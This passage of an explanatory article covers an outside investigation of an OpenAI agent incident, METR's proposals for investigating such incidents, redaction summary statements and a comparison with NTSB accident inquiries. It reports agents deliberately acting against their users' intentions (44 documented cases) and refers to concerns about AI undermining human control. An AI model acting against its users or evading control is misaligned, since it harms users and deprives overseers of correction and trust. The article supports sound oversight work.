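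The investigators also couldn't judge OpenAI's response. To do so, they would have needed to see the alerts its staff received from May onwards and the messages staff exchanged about them, and to review the planned repairs. OpenAI published an account on the same day as the outside report, but the investigators had not seen it beforehand and could not confirm its accuracy. They also had no transcripts of the later compromise of OpenAI's systems.

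METR had asked for much more in its July proposal, having already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, it wants AI companies to track such incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst. Investigators would be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. For the deepest inquiries, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the resulting model differs.

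METR accepts that all this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigation was a reasonable first stage, but it did not address root causes, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

### The redaction summary statement

The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Because of the limit of 30, they paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. They omitted one passage because they were unsure what it meant and a paraphrase would have looked too precise. Losing the exact words matters because another expert might have read the same passage differently. As Cotra wrote a month later, researchers have no settled methods for measuring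 whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

The report opens with a redaction summary statement, in which the investigators say whether OpenAI removed anything important. They wrote that, except where noted, the company "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

When OpenAI wanted to remove something from the report, it and the investigators looked for wording that would tell readers what kind of information was missing. If they agreed, the report marked the gap with that description. If they could not agree and the investigators thought the information was important, the investigators would have to disclose in the statement that the report had an important gap it did not describe.

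METR has since used three such statements in its work on Anthropic. One is in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and the other two are in the November reports discussed in the previous section.

| Report | Redaction summary | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues on Hugging Face | OpenAI removed nothing important except where noted | The text identifies the important gaps |
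| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but removed nothing | The review has no gaps, but its only evidence was Anthropic's internal risk report |
| METR on the risks of automated research | The text describes every important removal | The text identifies the important gaps |
| METR on the speed of Anthropic's research | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence | The conclusions rest largely on METR's judgement |

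The company may have removed material even when the statement is favourable. In the Hugging Face report, the marked gaps include how OpenAI trained and used the research model. There may also be unmarked gaps that the investigators considered unimportant. The statement doesn't cover evidence they never received, so they could have included it in their second draft, when they had evidence of less than a third of the relevant activity.

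If a company vetoes an entire report, nobody outside will read the report's redaction summary either, so readers of the published reviews can't tell whether there were others.

### The comparison with air accidents

Critics of the Hugging Face investigation objected that no other industry would call it independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed on the questions, edited the report and could decide whether the investigators would return. The critics wanted something closer to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air accidents, and some wanted a law to require it for incidents above a certain severity.

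The NTSB can demand records and testimony, decides for itself what to investigate, and writes its own conclusions, so an airline can't remove a passage that embarrasses it. Manufacturers and airlines help it establish the facts because they know the aircraft best, but they take no part in its analysis. The law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit voice recordings, and bars people who sue for damages from using its findings on the cause of a crash. AI companies could reasonably ask for similar protections in exchange for giving up control of the report.

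Wijk and colleagues defend their investigation as an "excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, answered their questions openly and supplied over a thousand unredacted transcripts. The investigators knew that a company that regretted inviting outsiders might not do so again, and that other companies might learn from its experience. They admit that this concern affected some of their decisions while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

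That is a good reason for tact when access is voluntary, but a stronger reason not to rely on voluntary access. The critics are right that the investigation was far from independent, but without it, outsiders would have had little with which to check OpenAI's account of what its agents did and why.

On 30 September, METR's president also testified about the incident before a US Senate subcommittee, whose members could demand more evidence. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had actually observed from AI systems. The regulators looking into OpenAI can seek some of the missing evidence without an invitation.

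The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month and a final one a year or more later. The Hugging Face report resembles a preliminary report, but in late November Goyal and colleagues still described it as the only external investigation. For anyone to produce a final report, OpenAI has to keep the encrypted research model and its training records, because nobody could rerun the test without the model.
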